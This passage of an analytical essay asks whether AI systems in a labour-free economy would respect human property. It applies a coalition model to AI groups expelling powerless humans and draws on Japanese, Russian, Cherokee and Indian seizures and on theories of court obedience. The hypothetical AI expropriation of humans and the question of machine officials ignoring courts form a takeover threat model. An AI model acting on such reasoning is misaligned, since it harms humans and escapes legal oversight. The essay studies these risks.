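Nobody could measure an extra risk of 0.05 points a year, so the AI systems would have to guess, and their guess would depend on how clear the line between humans and machines was. If the line was blurred, seizing human property might well add several points to everyone's risk. If it was clear, the AI systems might put the added risk at practically zero, and then even 1% of the world's wealth would be worth taking.

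The calculation also looks less reassuring for partial seizures. Assadi's defense of human property mainly concerns total expropriation, and he told Filan that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, though unjust. If the AI systems took only 10% of what humans owned, they would gain a tenth as much as from taking everything, but the seizure would look much more like an ordinary tax and might barely frighten other owners. Ten successive 10% levies would leave humans with about 35% of their original property.

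### A model of coalitions that cannot make promises

The calculation assumes that the AI systems know the risk of being next. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin work out who would be next in societies where no institution can hold the powerful to their promises.

In the model, each person or group has some power. Under majority rule, any coalition with more than half of the total power can expel everyone else. Those expelled lose everything and cannot return. The remaining members divide the resources, for example in proportion to their power, so each wants to be in a coalition with as little total power as possible. But another expulsion may follow, and nobody can credibly promise to stop. Members therefore look ahead and refuse to join a coalition that would later expel them.

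Economists call a coalition self-enforcing if no part of it could throw out the rest and then survive as a coalition itself. Among the self-enforcing coalitions powerful enough to win, the one with the least total power ends up in charge. If no coalition smaller than the whole group meets both conditions, everybody stays.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin did not write about AI, and the numbers in the following application are invented. Suppose one group of AI systems has power 5, another has power 4, and humans have power $h$.

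If $h$ is 2, the total power is 11, and no group has more than half of it. Any two groups together do, so the two AI groups could throw out the humans. But the group with power 5 would then have more than half of the remaining 9 and would throw out the group with power 4. The weaker AI group foresees this and refuses. Every other pair fails because its stronger member would likewise expel the weaker one. All three groups therefore stay, including the humans, even though they are the weakest.

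If $h$ is 0.5, the total is 9.5, and the AI group with power 5 has more than half on its own. It throws out the humans and the other AI group, and both lose everything. The same happens whenever $h$ is below 1, the gap in power between the two AI groups. Just above 1, the humans and the weaker AI group can together outweigh the strongest group, and everyone stays.

Adding a third AI group, with power 3, changes the outcome again. The three AI groups can keep one another in check without the humans, because none has more than half of their combined power of 12 and no two could trust each other after expelling the third. If $h$ is 0.5, they throw out the humans and stop there, because each knows that none of them will be next. If $h$ is 2, the humans do surprisingly well, because they and the AI groups with power 4 and 3 together have 9 out of 14, enough to throw out the strongest group. None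 of these three has more than half of the 9, so they can live together afterwards.

A rule that makes expulsion harder can hurt the weakest. In the earlier example, two AI groups have power 5 and 4, and humans have power 2. Suppose expelling anyone now took more than 60% of the power. Once the humans were gone, the stronger AI group would have 5 of the remaining 9, or about 56%, which is too little to expel the weaker one. The weaker AI group would therefore no longer need the humans for protection, and the two AI groups would expel them together.

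| Power of the AI groups | Power of humans | Share needed to expel | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 2 | More than 50% | Everyone |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | More than 50% | Only the AI group with power 5 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 2 | More than 50% | Humans and the AI groups with power 4 and 3 |
| 5, 4 and 3 | 0.5 | More than 50% | The three AI groups |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | More than 60% | The two AI groups |

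Humans with no power always lose their property. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that everyone has at least a little power, but their reasoning extends to zero. Any coalition can drop a powerless member without becoming weaker. If the other members are stable without the humans, they drop the humans and keep the humans' property. If they are not stable, some of them will throw out the others, and powerless humans cannot change which side wins. The survivors then face the same choice. When shares depend only on power, the others neither gain nor lose by keeping a powerless member, but that member's share is zero.

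In an economy without human labor or soldiers, $h$ might be close to zero. Machines loyal to humans could raise it, and so could votes that the machines respected. Either might be enough, even if it left humans far short of a majority, as long as the AI groups were so evenly matched that a small ally mattered.

In Grace's and Assadi's accounts, the fear of being next arises because everybody learns from a seizure that such things can happen. In the model, everybody already knows exactly who could throw out whom, so they learn nothing from a seizure, and AI groups that are safe from one another have no reason to spare a third party. Real AI systems would be less certain about one another's power and intentions, so a group that looked safe might take the robbery of humans as a warning. An AI that wanted others to trust it in future deals would also have to consider its reputation.

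The model also leaves out the losses from conflict. It assumes that expelling a group takes no resources and that the amount to be divided stays the same however many workers the winners expel. Counting the lost output would mostly help the weaker AI groups, which do useful work, rather than humans, who don't. Counting the losses from fighting might help humans more. Assadi points out that insurgents regularly do serious damage to armies they could never defeat, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AI systems' property became, the more there would be for humans to destroy, unless AI systems also became much better at guarding it.

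## Three seizures: samurai stipends, Russian industry and Japanese farmland

Assadi uses historical examples in *The case for AI property rights* to support his claim that expropriation leaves even the robbers poorer. His main example is war communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt to run Russia between 1918 and 1921 with almost no private industry or legal trade. He also mentions Cambodia in the 1970s. But both regimes took from nearly everyone, including the people who grew the food. Humans in the scenario would grow nothing, so AI systems could take their property without taking anything from those who work.

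Japan twice took property from a narrower class of owners, its hereditary warriors in the 1870s and its landlords after the Second World War. If seizures do harm mainly by reducing trust, these two should have damaged the economy too, even though the owners produced little with what they lost.

### The samurai

The samurai were a hereditary warrior class that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868. They made up about 5% of the population and lived on stipends, usually of rice, that their lords paid from peasants' taxes. After more than two centuries of peace, many worked as clerks. In 1868 a group of samurai, mostly from the southwestern domains of Satsuma and Choshu, overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a new government under the emperor. The lords formally handed over their domains in 1869. By 1871 the government had abolished the domains and taken on the duty to pay the stipends.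 In 1873 it began to conscript commoners into a modern army.

The government was now supporting a warrior class that it no longer needed. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang 2023) puts the stipends at a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. The historian Andrew Gordon, cited by the online encyclopedia SamuraiWiki, puts them at up to half of state revenue around 1873. Many former samurai still did useful work as officials, teachers and police officers, but they earned salaries for that work in addition to the stipends they received by birth.

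In December 1873 the government taxed the stipends and offered people with small ones a buyout, half in cash and half in government paper. The National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)* is an example of this paper. In 1874 the government extended the offer to all stipend holders, and about a third of those eligible took it. In 1876 it compulsorily converted all remaining stipends into bonds.

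The terms depended on the size of the stipend. According to *Samurai disestablished*, an article on the conversion, people with stipends of 1,000 yen a year or more received bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years of income, which paid 5% interest. People with smaller stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years of income, which paid up to 7%. Multiplying the years of income by the interest rate gives a samurai's new income as a share of the old. This was $5 \times 5\% = 25\%$ on the worst terms and $14 \times 7\% = 98\%$ on the best. Basco and Tang likewise report that the largest holders lost 75% of their income while the poorest lost almost nothing.

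The poorest samurai had little left to lose, because earlier cuts had shrunk their stipends. About 313,000 people received bonds, with a total face value of 174 million yen. The largest group, some 262,000 people with 7% bonds, held a little over 400 yen each. Their interest came to about 8 sen (0.08 yen) a day, roughly a third of what an unskilled laborer earned in Tokyo. The price of rice then about doubled between 1877 and 1880, so the same interest bought about half as much rice. Rice was cheap again by 1884, but this helped only those who still had their bonds, and many had sold them.

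Unlike humans in the scenario, the samurai could fight. Several small revolts broke out in 1876, a few months after the government had also banned samurai from wearing swords in public. In February 1877 Saigo Takamori, who had helped overthrow the shogun, marched out of Satsuma with an army that grew to around 30,000 men. The government's largely conscript army had defeated him by September.

The war cost the government about 42 million yen. Basco and Tang estimate that its annual payments to the samurai fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the conversion, so the war used up about two years of savings. The government printed much of the money, which helped cause the inflation. It borrowed another 15 million yen from the Fifteenth National Bank, which the former lords had founded with their stipend bonds, so the richest people it had expropriated helped pay for the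 war against poorer samurai.

Farmers fared better. In late 1876 they rioted against the land tax, and in January 1877 the government cut it from 3% to 2.5% of the value of the land. The government had good reason to give way, because farmers grew its food, their land tax supplied most of its revenue, and a samurai revolt was brewing.

The economy did not collapse. A new law allowed national banks to use the bonds as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years. Former samurai and nobles supplied 76% of the banks' capital. Basco and Tang compared regions of Japan between 1874 and 1940 and found that services grew faster and farming more slowly where samurai had received more bonds per inhabitant and railways had arrived early.

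The evidence that the seizure didn't prevent growth is much stronger than the evidence that it made Japan richer. Comparing regions shows which ones did better, but not how the whole country would have done if the government had kept paying stipends. Only 27% of the bonds by value went into national banks, and the economic historian Kozo Yamamura thinks the samurai played a modest part in building modern banking.

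### Russia under war communism

The Bolsheviks seized power in the autumn of 1917, promising the land to the peasants, who soon divided up the landlords' estates. The new government took over the banks and cancelled the state's debts. In June 1918 it decreed the nationalization of large-scale industry without compensation. The constitution of July 1918 declared that those who do not work shall not eat. It also took the vote away from people who lived on interest, rents or profits, who had lost their property in the preceding months.

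The government also took from people who worked. It sent armed detachments to collect grain from peasants, who made up roughly four-fifths of the population. In principle, it left them only what they needed for food and seed. Private trade in grain was a crime.

Many former owners fled or supported the White armies, which had lost the civil war by the end of 1920. The peasants sowed less, hid grain and eventually rebelled in several provinces. In March 1921 the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among the Bolsheviks' keenest supporters, also rebelled. The government crushed these revolts, but that month it replaced grain requisitioning with a tax and allowed peasants to sell whatever they had left after paying it. This began the New Economic Policy, which also let small private businesses operate again.

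In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80% under war communism and the grain harvest by 40%. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income for the period, using the same borders throughout. Converted so that 1913 equals 100, their estimates look like this:

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1921 | 1927/28 |
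|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 16 | 118 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 73 | 49 | 100 |
| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 45 | 111 |
| Transport | 79 | 21 | 21 | 106 |
| National income | 82 | 50 | 38 | 110 |

Assadi's figure for industry is about right for large factories, whose output fell by 84%. Small workshops did better, so industrial output as a whole fell by about 74%. Markevich and Harrison combine grain with other farm products, but they find that agricultural output fell by 55% between 1913 and 1921, which suggests that 40% is, if anything, too low.

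However, war communism did not cause all of this decline. Roughly a third of it, in both large-scale industry and agriculture, had already happened by 1917, during the First World War, and the rest coincided with a civil war.

Markevich and Harrison argue that confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Half of the fall in large-scale industrial output came in 1918, before the fighting peaked in 1919, and the decline was concentrated in the sectors that the state was nationalizing. That year, output fell by 57% in large-scale industry but by only 6% in small-scale industry, most of which the state did not try to nationalize until late 1920.

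There are other explanations for the fall in 1918. Large factories lost their military orders when Russia left the world war, and they lost coal and iron from Ukraine, which German troops occupied for most of the year. The table also includes Ukraine's own output, although the Bolsheviks could confiscate very little there at the time. Transport fell even more than large-scale industry, even though the state had owned most of the railways before the revolution. Markevich and Harrison warn that the data for 1918 are the worst of all. Confiscation probably did great harm to industry, but the size of that harm is very uncertain.

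The harm to farming is easier to explain, because a peasant who expects to lose everything above subsistence has no reason to grow more. War and bad weather also contributed. The 1921 harvest was the third disastrous one in a row and led to a catastrophic famine. Markevich and Harrison estimate that war, hunger and disease caused about 13 million premature deaths between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the world war.

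Assadi points out that Lenin retreated from abolishing property within a few years, but this did not help most of the former owners. The state kept the large factories, and their old shareholders got no compensation. These factories and the farms were still producing more by 1927/28 than in 1913. The recovery seems to have depended more on letting people sell what they made again than on returning property to its former owners.

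But this recovery mostly put idle capacity back to work. The population had also grown, so income per head in 1928 was still about 3% below its 1913 level, and about a quarter below where it would have been had it kept growing at its modest prewar rate. Two wars caused part of this gap, and running industry without private owners may have caused some of the rest.

Taking from producers doesn't always make total output collapse, either. From 1929 Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. Markevich and Harrison estimate that the resulting famine killed 5.5 to 6.5 million people. Yet total output held up, because the state stayed intact and could move food from the peasants to soldiers and industrial workers. The leaders who gave the orders did not go hungry, and their party ruled until 1991. Assadi's argument holds only if expropriation hurts the people who decide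 on it, and a government strong enough to control who gets food can avoid much of that harm.

### Japanese landlords

Before the Second World War, tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland and often gave the landlord about half their rice. Some landlords farmed part of their land themselves, but others lived in town and did little except collect rent. In earlier decades, however, landlords' profits had supplied part of the capital for small industries, as Dore notes in *Land Reform and Japan's Economic Development*.

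Bills to strengthen tenants' rights had repeatedly failed in Japan's parliament before the war. After the country's defeat, the government drafted a mild reform that would have let landlords keep up to five hectares of rented land. In December 1945, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Allied occupation, issued a memorandum calling for a fairer deal for those who worked the soil (Williamson 1951, *Land Reform in Japan*). His staff then negotiated a stronger law, which parliament passed in October 1946.

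Under this law the government bought all rented land from absentee landlords and, in most of Japan, any rented land above one hectare from resident landlords. It then sold the land to the tenants. The Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries of Japan, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, puts the purchases at 1.74 million hectares, roughly a third of all farmland. Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, found that by 1950 the share of farmland worked by tenants had fallen to about 10%, and that 62% of farmers owned all the land they worked, up from 30% before the war.

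Inflation wiped out most of the value of the landlords' compensation. Officials had calculated a nominally fair price for the land in the autumn of 1945, based on the price of rice and the cost of growing it, and they never adjusted it. The government price for 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen at that time to 4,600 yen by 1949 and more than 6,200 in 1950. By then an average rice field cost about 5% of what it yielded in a year. The law gave tenants 24 years to pay, but hardly any needed that long. Ouchi concludes that the landlords lost their land practically without compensation, and that some became paupers.

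The Japanese landlords did not take up arms, with an American army in the country. Some took land back from their tenants, legally or illegally, before the government could buy it. Many others sued, arguing that the purchases violated the constitution. The Supreme Court's main judgment against them came in December 1953, though Ouchi dates their defeat there to 1956. The court ruled that the constitution required reasonable compensation, not the full market price. The landlords lobbied for years afterward, and in 1965 parliament voted them an additional payment.

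The occupation also mattered because the Americans owned no rice fields in Japan and were going to leave, so they had nothing to fear from the precedent. Assadi assumes that those who take property also own property under the same system. AI systems whose wealth consisted of computers and factories might worry as little about a seizure of houses and farmland as the Americans did, unless they thought computers could be next.

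Economists disagree about whether the reform helped farming. Takeuchi's *Agricultural Problems of Japan* (1961) credits it with reviving agriculture and raising productivity, because farmers work harder on their own land. Kitamura's *Tillers of Prosperity* (2022) found that the reform led farmers to adopt more low-cost machines once these became available. The machines freed young people to take jobs in the cities.

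Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, agrees that farm output grew after the war, but doubts that the reform caused this. He thinks better technical knowledge and the return of fertilizer, which had been scarce during the war, are more likely causes. Ramseyer, a law professor at Harvard, calls the success story a fable. In his data, productivity grew most slowly in the areas where the most land changed hands, though these areas also had the most tenants before the reform and may have differed in other ways. He argues that the reform cut off a source of credit, because a lease, like a loan, lets people farm land they cannot afford to buy.

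*Do partial land rights increase productivity and investment?* (Takayama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2022) describes research on the effects of land reform as inconclusive. Kitamura and Ramseyer could both be right, since a farmer can buy a tractor and still have too little land to use it well. Ouchi, who admired the reform, complained in the 1960s that tiny, scattered plots were holding agriculture back. Even so, the dispute is about whether Japanese farm output grew a little faster or slower than it otherwise would have, whereas output in Russia fell by more than half.

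### Idle owners and working owners

Seizure did the most harm in Russia, where it took from people who were producing and left peasants with less reason to work. Ending the samurai's stipends did not reduce planting in Japan, because the stipends came from taxes that farmers paid anyway. After the postwar land reform, Japanese tenants went on farming the same fields but could now keep the whole crop, apart from taxes and compulsory deliveries to the government. In both Japanese cases, the people who did the work had at least as much reason to work as before.

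This supports Filan's objection that cutting out owners who produce nothing need not damage the economy much, but it doesn't prove it, because the cases differ in other ways too. Russia was fighting a civil war, while both Japanese governments had working courts and tax offices. Those governments also took a clearly defined kind of property and gave a little in return, whereas the Bolsheviks seemed ready to take almost anything. Three cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

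But AI systems that wanted human property could copy most of the methods that made the Japanese seizures easy to carry out. They could act through a statute, limit it to one kind of asset and pay in bonds. They would also find it easier than the Bolsheviks did to avoid harming producers, because no humans would be producers in their economy.

Unlike the stipends, some human property might still be productive. If humans chose which firms to invest in and did it well, expropriating them would do the economy some harm. The landlords Dore describes once played this role in small industry. If AI systems invested better than people did, human shareholders would be more like the samurai, receiving income that others had produced and others could just as easily spend.

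### Did other owners take fright?

Evidence from the 1870s mostly goes against the mutual-interest argument's prediction that seizing idle property, even if it doesn't disrupt production directly, will frighten other owners into investing less. In 1873 the Japanese government borrowed £2.4 million in London, largely to buy out stipends, so foreign investors were willing to finance the first stage of the seizure. The seizure evidently didn't ruin the government's credit at home either. In 1878, the year after Saigo's defeat, the government sold the Japanese public a new 6% bond at 80 yen per 100 yen of face value. Buyers therefore earned 7.5%, about the same return as the London investors had received five years earlier.

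Basco and Tang suggest that inflation may have made samurai doubt whether the government would honor its bonds, but this doubt may have led them to invest in businesses sooner. While the government was taking away stipends, it was making farmland, a more important kind of property, more secure. From 1872 it issued title deeds to farmers and let them buy and sell land freely.

The postwar case is a harder test of whether seizing a few kinds of property scares other owners out of investing, because the government took much else besides farmland. It imposed a one-time wealth tax that reached 90% on the largest fortunes, and the occupation broke up the large family-owned conglomerates and forced the families to sell their shares. Japanese businesses still invested heavily, and the economy grew by roughly 8% or 9% a year over the 1950s.

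Investors could have seen the land seizure as a result of losing the war, and so unlikely to be repeated. American aid and orders for the Korean War may also have made up for any reluctance to invest. The boom therefore shows only that any fear of another seizure was too weak to stop it.

The fear does seem to have lasted among Japanese owners of farmland. For decades they were reluctant to rent it out, even when they no longer wanted to farm it, because they thought they might never get it back. They had good reason to worry, since the law controlled rents and made it very difficult to remove a tenant. But this worry about renting out farmland didn't stop the same families from putting money in the bank or buying shares. Owners of other property had likewise stayed calm after the pension seizures in Argentina, Hungary and Poland.

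In the earlier calculation, AI systems would refrain from seizing human property only if the precedent sufficiently raised their own risk of losing everything. Both Japanese seizures suggest that taking a single, clearly marked kind of property raises that risk very little, which is another reason to follow Hanson's advice against separate institutions for humans.

The samurai and the landlords could also earn a living by working. Many samurai found jobs in the government, the police and the schools, though others fell into poverty. Ouchi writes that landlords and their children were fairly well educated, and that quite a few went into the professions or got jobs in village offices and farm cooperatives. A family that lost its rice fields in 1947 could live on a teacher's salary, and its members still had the vote when parliament considered compensation. In an economy without human labor,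 people who lost their shares could not replace the income by working.

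## Courts without an army: the Cherokee Nation and India's princes

Many Japanese landlords sued over the loss of their farmland, but the judges ruled against them, so the government never had to decide whether to obey a ruling that would have wrecked its reform. Judges command no troops, so when they rule against a government or a big company, other people have to carry out the order, often against someone much stronger than the court. Yet the losers usually obey. Philosophers and economists have explained this in several ways, and how well human lawsuits would work in an AI-run economy depends partly on which explanation is right.

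### Threats, opinion and acceptance

The English legal philosopher John Austin (1790–1859) thought that laws are a sovereign's commands, backed by threats. He defined a sovereign as a person or body that most people habitually obey and that doesn't habitually obey anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Austin*, he treated judge-made law as the sovereign's tacit commands. On this view, people would obey a court because they expect the sovereign to punish them if they don't.

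This leaves a lot unexplained. Rules about making wills and contracts don't threaten anyone with punishment. A new king can rely on the old laws on his first day, before anyone has got into the habit of obeying him. Austin had trouble identifying the sovereign in his own country, and settled on the king, the House of Lords and everyone who could vote for the House of Commons.

Threats also can't explain why the people who carry them out obey. Hume raised this problem in *Of the First Principles of Government*, about 90 years before Austin's lectures. He observed that the governed are always stronger than those who govern them, so every government rests on opinion. Even a sultan who drives his subjects like animals has to win over his guards, because one man can subdue only a few people by his own strength. Hume meant the opinions that the government is useful, that the ruler has a right to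 rule, and that people have a right to what they own.

If machines did all the policing and fighting, the governed would no longer be stronger than their rulers, and human opinion would matter much less. But rulers would still need the machines to obey them. For machine guards, the counterpart of opinion is whatever determines whose orders they follow, whether training, instructions or their own interests.

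Hume also noticed that a class can own much of a country for centuries without governing it, as long as the constitution gives it no power. If it has even a small share of power, he thought, it can gradually expand that share to match its wealth, as the House of Commons had done. If he was right, giving property-owning AI systems even a few votes could eventually give them political power to match their wealth.

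The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built his theory on criticism of Austin. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that a legal system exists only if people generally obey its rules, whether from fear or for any other reason, and its officials accept a common set of rules about what counts as law, how to change it and who settles disputes. Officials accept these rules in Hart's sense if they treat them as shared standards and criticize colleagues who break them, even if they do so out of self-interest, out of habit or because everyone else does. Hart admitted that a society in which only officials accepted the rules would still have a legal system, though its citizens would be like sheep and might end up in the slaughterhouse.

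Howarth and Stark, in *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules*, asked 30 senior British civil servants, military officers, police chiefs and council executives whether they would refuse a political instruction that they knew to be unlawful. Many said they would. One senior civil servant pointed out that ministers are infuriated by court rulings against deportations but obey them rather than just putting people on planes. Some others said they would carry out an order they knew to be unlawful once the minister had put it in writing. About half of those in central government seemed to think that the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, had some power to settle what the law is. The sample was small and leaned toward retired officials, and people may not act as they say they would in an interview. Still, the study suggests that a legal system can work even if its officials disagree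 about whom to obey in a conflict.

If AI systems took over these jobs, Hart's condition would apply to them. The rules that mattered would be the ones the AI inspectors, bailiffs and police accepted, and humans would be the sheep. Developers might try to secure this acceptance by training AI systems to obey the law. But an AI inspector could face the same conflict as a British civil servant if the government running it told it to ignore a court. Human officials differ from one another in how they respond, so a minister who wants something illegal has to worry that somebody will refuse. A million copies of one model would probably all respond alike. If they all refused, courts would be safer than they are today, but if they all complied, courts would be nearly powerless against the government.

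### A court without police

Hart doesn't explain why officials would keep accepting the rules when doing so leaves them worse off. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) complain that theories of legal order tend to assume either an authority that punishes people or a willingness to comply. Such theories leave unexplained either how order can arise without an authority or where the willingness comes from.

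Hadfield and Weingast had already built a model that assumes neither. It appeared in *What is Law?*, a 2011 preprint published in a journal in 2012. In the model, two buyers regularly pay a seller in advance. There are no police, but a court announces whether the seller has cheated. The buyers can punish the seller only by refusing to buy for a while.

Suppose that each buyer pays \$100 per delivery, that a delivery costs the seller \$55, and that the seller values next month's money at 90% of this month's. Cheating one buyer saves \$55. If only the victim then stays away for a month, the seller loses a profit of \$45, worth \$40.50 today, so cheating pays. If both buyers stay away, the seller loses \$81, and cheating doesn't pay. In general, with price $P$, cost $c$ and discount factor $\delta$, it takes both buyers to deter the seller when

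$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}P < c < \frac{2\delta}{1+2\delta}P.$$

With these numbers, that means any cost between about \$47 and \$64.

The other buyer has to give up a purchase to punish a wrong done to somebody else. Suppose an honest delivery is worth \$150 to her, and the seller gets a chance to cheat her a fifth of the time. Without protection, buying is worth $0.8 \times 150 - 100 = 20$ dollars a month to her on average. With protection, it is worth \$50. So boycotting for a month costs her \$20, and keeping the seller honest gains her \$30 in every later month. If she doesn't join the boycott, the seller and the first buyer conclude that she no longer thinks the court's rulings are worth defending, and the seller can then cheat both buyers.

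The buyers need the court because they may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may regard a delivery four days late as a breach and the other as normal. They can punish together only if they share one answer, so the court's rulings must be public, clear and fairly stable, and must condemn enough of what each buyer cares about. The court doesn't need an army, because it tells people who can already punish when to do so. Hadfield and Weingast think something like this happened in medieval Iceland and in California during the Gold Rush.

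This supports the persistence answer, since AI-run firms could use a court in the same way. But Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two buyers are enough to deter the seller, the court has no need to protect a third. Their example is an elite whose courts condemn a seller who cheats one of its members but not one who cheats a peasant. In an economy without human labor, human customers would be in the peasant's position once the firms could deter one another without them. Humans could still threaten to stop spending their dividends, but dilution would weaken this threat every year.

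The model shows only that a court *could* leave humans out. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that rules written for persons in general are more likely to catch on than rules written for named individuals, because nobody knows in advance whom the court will have to satisfy. AI-run firms might therefore keep rules that happen to cover humans because rewriting them would be inconvenient. In Georgia in the 1830s, however, the people who controlled the courts had a good reason to rewrite the rules.

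### The Cherokee Nation wins in court

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper. They lived mostly by farming land in the southeastern United States that federal treaties guaranteed to them. Georgia wanted the part inside its borders, especially after prospectors found gold there. It declared Cherokee laws void, barred Cherokee from testifying against white people in most cases, and required white people living on Cherokee land to get a state license.

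The Cherokee went to the US Supreme Court. In December 1830 the Court agreed to review Georgia's conviction of George Tassels, a Cherokee man, for murder, but Georgia hanged him before the Court could hear the case. In 1831 the Court dismissed *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*, ruling that the Cherokee were not a foreign nation and so could not sue there. The Cherokee needed a plaintiff whose case the Court could take. Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, had refused to get a license, and Georgia sentenced him and his colleague Elizur Butler to four years of hard labor.

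On March 3, 1832, in *Worcester v. Georgia*, the Court threw out Worcester's conviction and held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept both men in prison. President Andrew Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee to move west, did nothing to help. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, he wrote to a friend that the decision "has fell still born" and could not coerce Georgia. He probably never made the remark attributed to him, that Chief Justice John Marshall had made his decision and should now enforce it. The Court never asked federal marshals to carry out the ruling, so Jackson technically had no order to disobey.

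Then South Carolina declared in November 1832 that federal tariffs were void within its borders. Jackson was determined to stop this and needed Georgia's support. *Cherokee Indian Cases* describes how he persuaded Georgia's governor to distance the state from South Carolina by freeing Worcester. The governor pardoned both missionaries in January 1833. The Cherokee's lawyers persuaded their clients to drop further lawsuits to avoid splitting the coalition against South Carolina.

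Less than a year after the ruling, a coalition did form to defend and enforce federal law, but it held together by sacrificing the Cherokee. According to HistoryNet, the Supreme Court came out of the crisis with more power than before. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's warning rather well. The politicians who fought for federal authority needed Georgia but not the Cherokee, and they could strengthen the courts without protecting the people who had won there.

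Georgia had meanwhile surveyed the Cherokee land and was giving it away to white citizens by lottery. In December 1835 a few hundred Cherokee met at New Echota. The nation had not chosen any of them to represent it, but they agreed to give up all its land in the East for \$5 million and land in what is now Oklahoma. The Cherokee National Council rejected the treaty, and Principal Chief John Ross never signed it. The Senate still ratified it in May 1836, with one vote more than the required two-thirds.

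An 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokee in the Southeast, a little over half of them in Georgia. In 1838 the army began using about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen to force out those who remained. HistoryNet puts the deaths at about 3,500. Butler, who was also a doctor and made the journey with the Cherokee, estimated more than 4,000. Either figure is more than a fifth of the 1835 count.

The lottery winners, by contrast, held titles that Georgia's courts respected. As in Tasmania, everyone knew which group the law protected. Hanson's advice to share institutions would have been hard for the Cherokee to follow, because Georgia's statutes explicitly treated them as a separate group even though they had copied many American institutions.

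### What the treaties were worth later

The Cherokee kept their claims, and some turned out to have value. The government had deducted part of the cost of removal from the money it owed them. In 1906 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about \$1.1 million for this deduction, plus interest from 1838. Some 30,000 people shared the money, but by then hardly anyone who had made the journey was still alive.

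The most important later ruling concerned the Creek, or Muscogee, whom the government had also driven west. Around 1900 Congress divided the tribes' shared lands in what is now eastern Oklahoma into individual plots, many of which soon passed to white owners. After statehood in 1907, Oklahoma governed the area as if the reservations had disappeared. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had never abolished the Creek reservation, so under an 1885 federal law the state could not prosecute Native Americans for serious crimes there. In March 2021 Oklahoma's highest criminal court applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation.

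Either side could have appealed to the persistence of institutions. The tribes had unrepealed treaties and statutes, while Oklahoma had more than a century of established practice, which Chief Justice John Roberts emphasized in his dissent. The Court followed the treaties and statutes by a single vote.

Unlike Georgia in 1832, Oklahoma obeyed. Its courts threw out convictions, and its prosecutors handed cases over to federal and tribal authorities. State officials in 2020 accepted the Supreme Court's final authority even when they hated its rulings, as Hart's theory requires. The tribes also had far more influence than before. Governor Kevin Stitt complains in The Wall Street Journal's *Nearly Imposed Anarchy on Oklahoma* (2026) that the tribes spend millions on campaign contributions every election cycle and are the largest advertisers in the state's media. Stitt is not neutral, but if he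 is right, the tribes now have some of the enforcement capacity that the Cherokee lacked in 1832.

Obeying was also relatively cheap. *McGirt* decided who may prosecute crimes, not who owns the land, so nobody in Tulsa lost a house.

Oklahoma then fought the ruling in court. In 2021 a state court refused to apply it to convictions that were already final. In 2022 the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that the state could still prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. The majority included Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the Court after *McGirt*. Neil Gorsuch, who had written *McGirt*, began his dissent with Worcester's arrest.

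In the next dispute, Alicia Stroble, a Muscogee citizen who lived on the reservation and worked for her tribe, argued that she owed no state income tax. At least 11,500 tribal citizens had asked for such an exemption, according to the Oklahoma Council of Public Affairs' *U.S. Supreme Court declines tribal income-tax case, leaving Oklahoma ruling intact*. Oklahoma's supreme court ruled against her six to three in July 2025, on the grounds that *McGirt* covered only criminal cases. KGOU's *Oklahoma asks SCOTUS to ignore Muscogee citizen tax dispute or 'revisit McGirt'* (2025) reports that the state's lawyers urged the US Supreme Court to reconsider *McGirt* itself if it took her appeal. The justices declined to hear it on April 6, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Skips Case Over Oklahoma Tax on Tribal Citizen*, 2026).

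The city of Tulsa agreed to leave the prosecution of Native Americans on the Muscogee reservation to the tribe. Oklahoma's governor sued to stop the agreement. In May 2026 the state's supreme court voided it by eight to one because the governor and a legislative committee hadn't approved it, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Supreme Court nullifies Tulsa, Muscogee Nation settlement agreement* (2026).

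Tribes are still bringing new claims. A judge has allowed lawsuits over hunting and fishing licenses to go ahead (Law360, *Okla. Tribes' Hunting Rights Suits Can Fire Away, Judge Says*). *U.S. appeals court to hear two major Oklahoma tribal sovereignty cases* (Pablo, 2026) describes arguments scheduled for November 17 about the status of the Osage reservation and the Muscogee Nation's authority over members of other tribes.

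A legal right can therefore become useful again nearly two centuries after its holders lose the power to enforce it. This one did because later Americans had come to regard treaties with tribes as binding, and because enforcing this treaty took nobody's land. People who lost their shares to AI systems might likewise hope that a later generation of AI would treat the old share registers as binding. The Cherokee experience suggests that their heirs might recover jurisdiction or a modest payment, but that the original owners would recover nothing.

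### India's princes win and then lose

When India became independent in 1947, it contained more than 550 princely states, whose rulers had governed them under British supervision. The new government persuaded the rulers to join India and then, over the next few years, to give up their states. In return it promised each ruler a tax-free annual payment, called a privy purse. The constitution of 1950 guaranteed these payments and put them in a part of the budget that parliament did not vote on.

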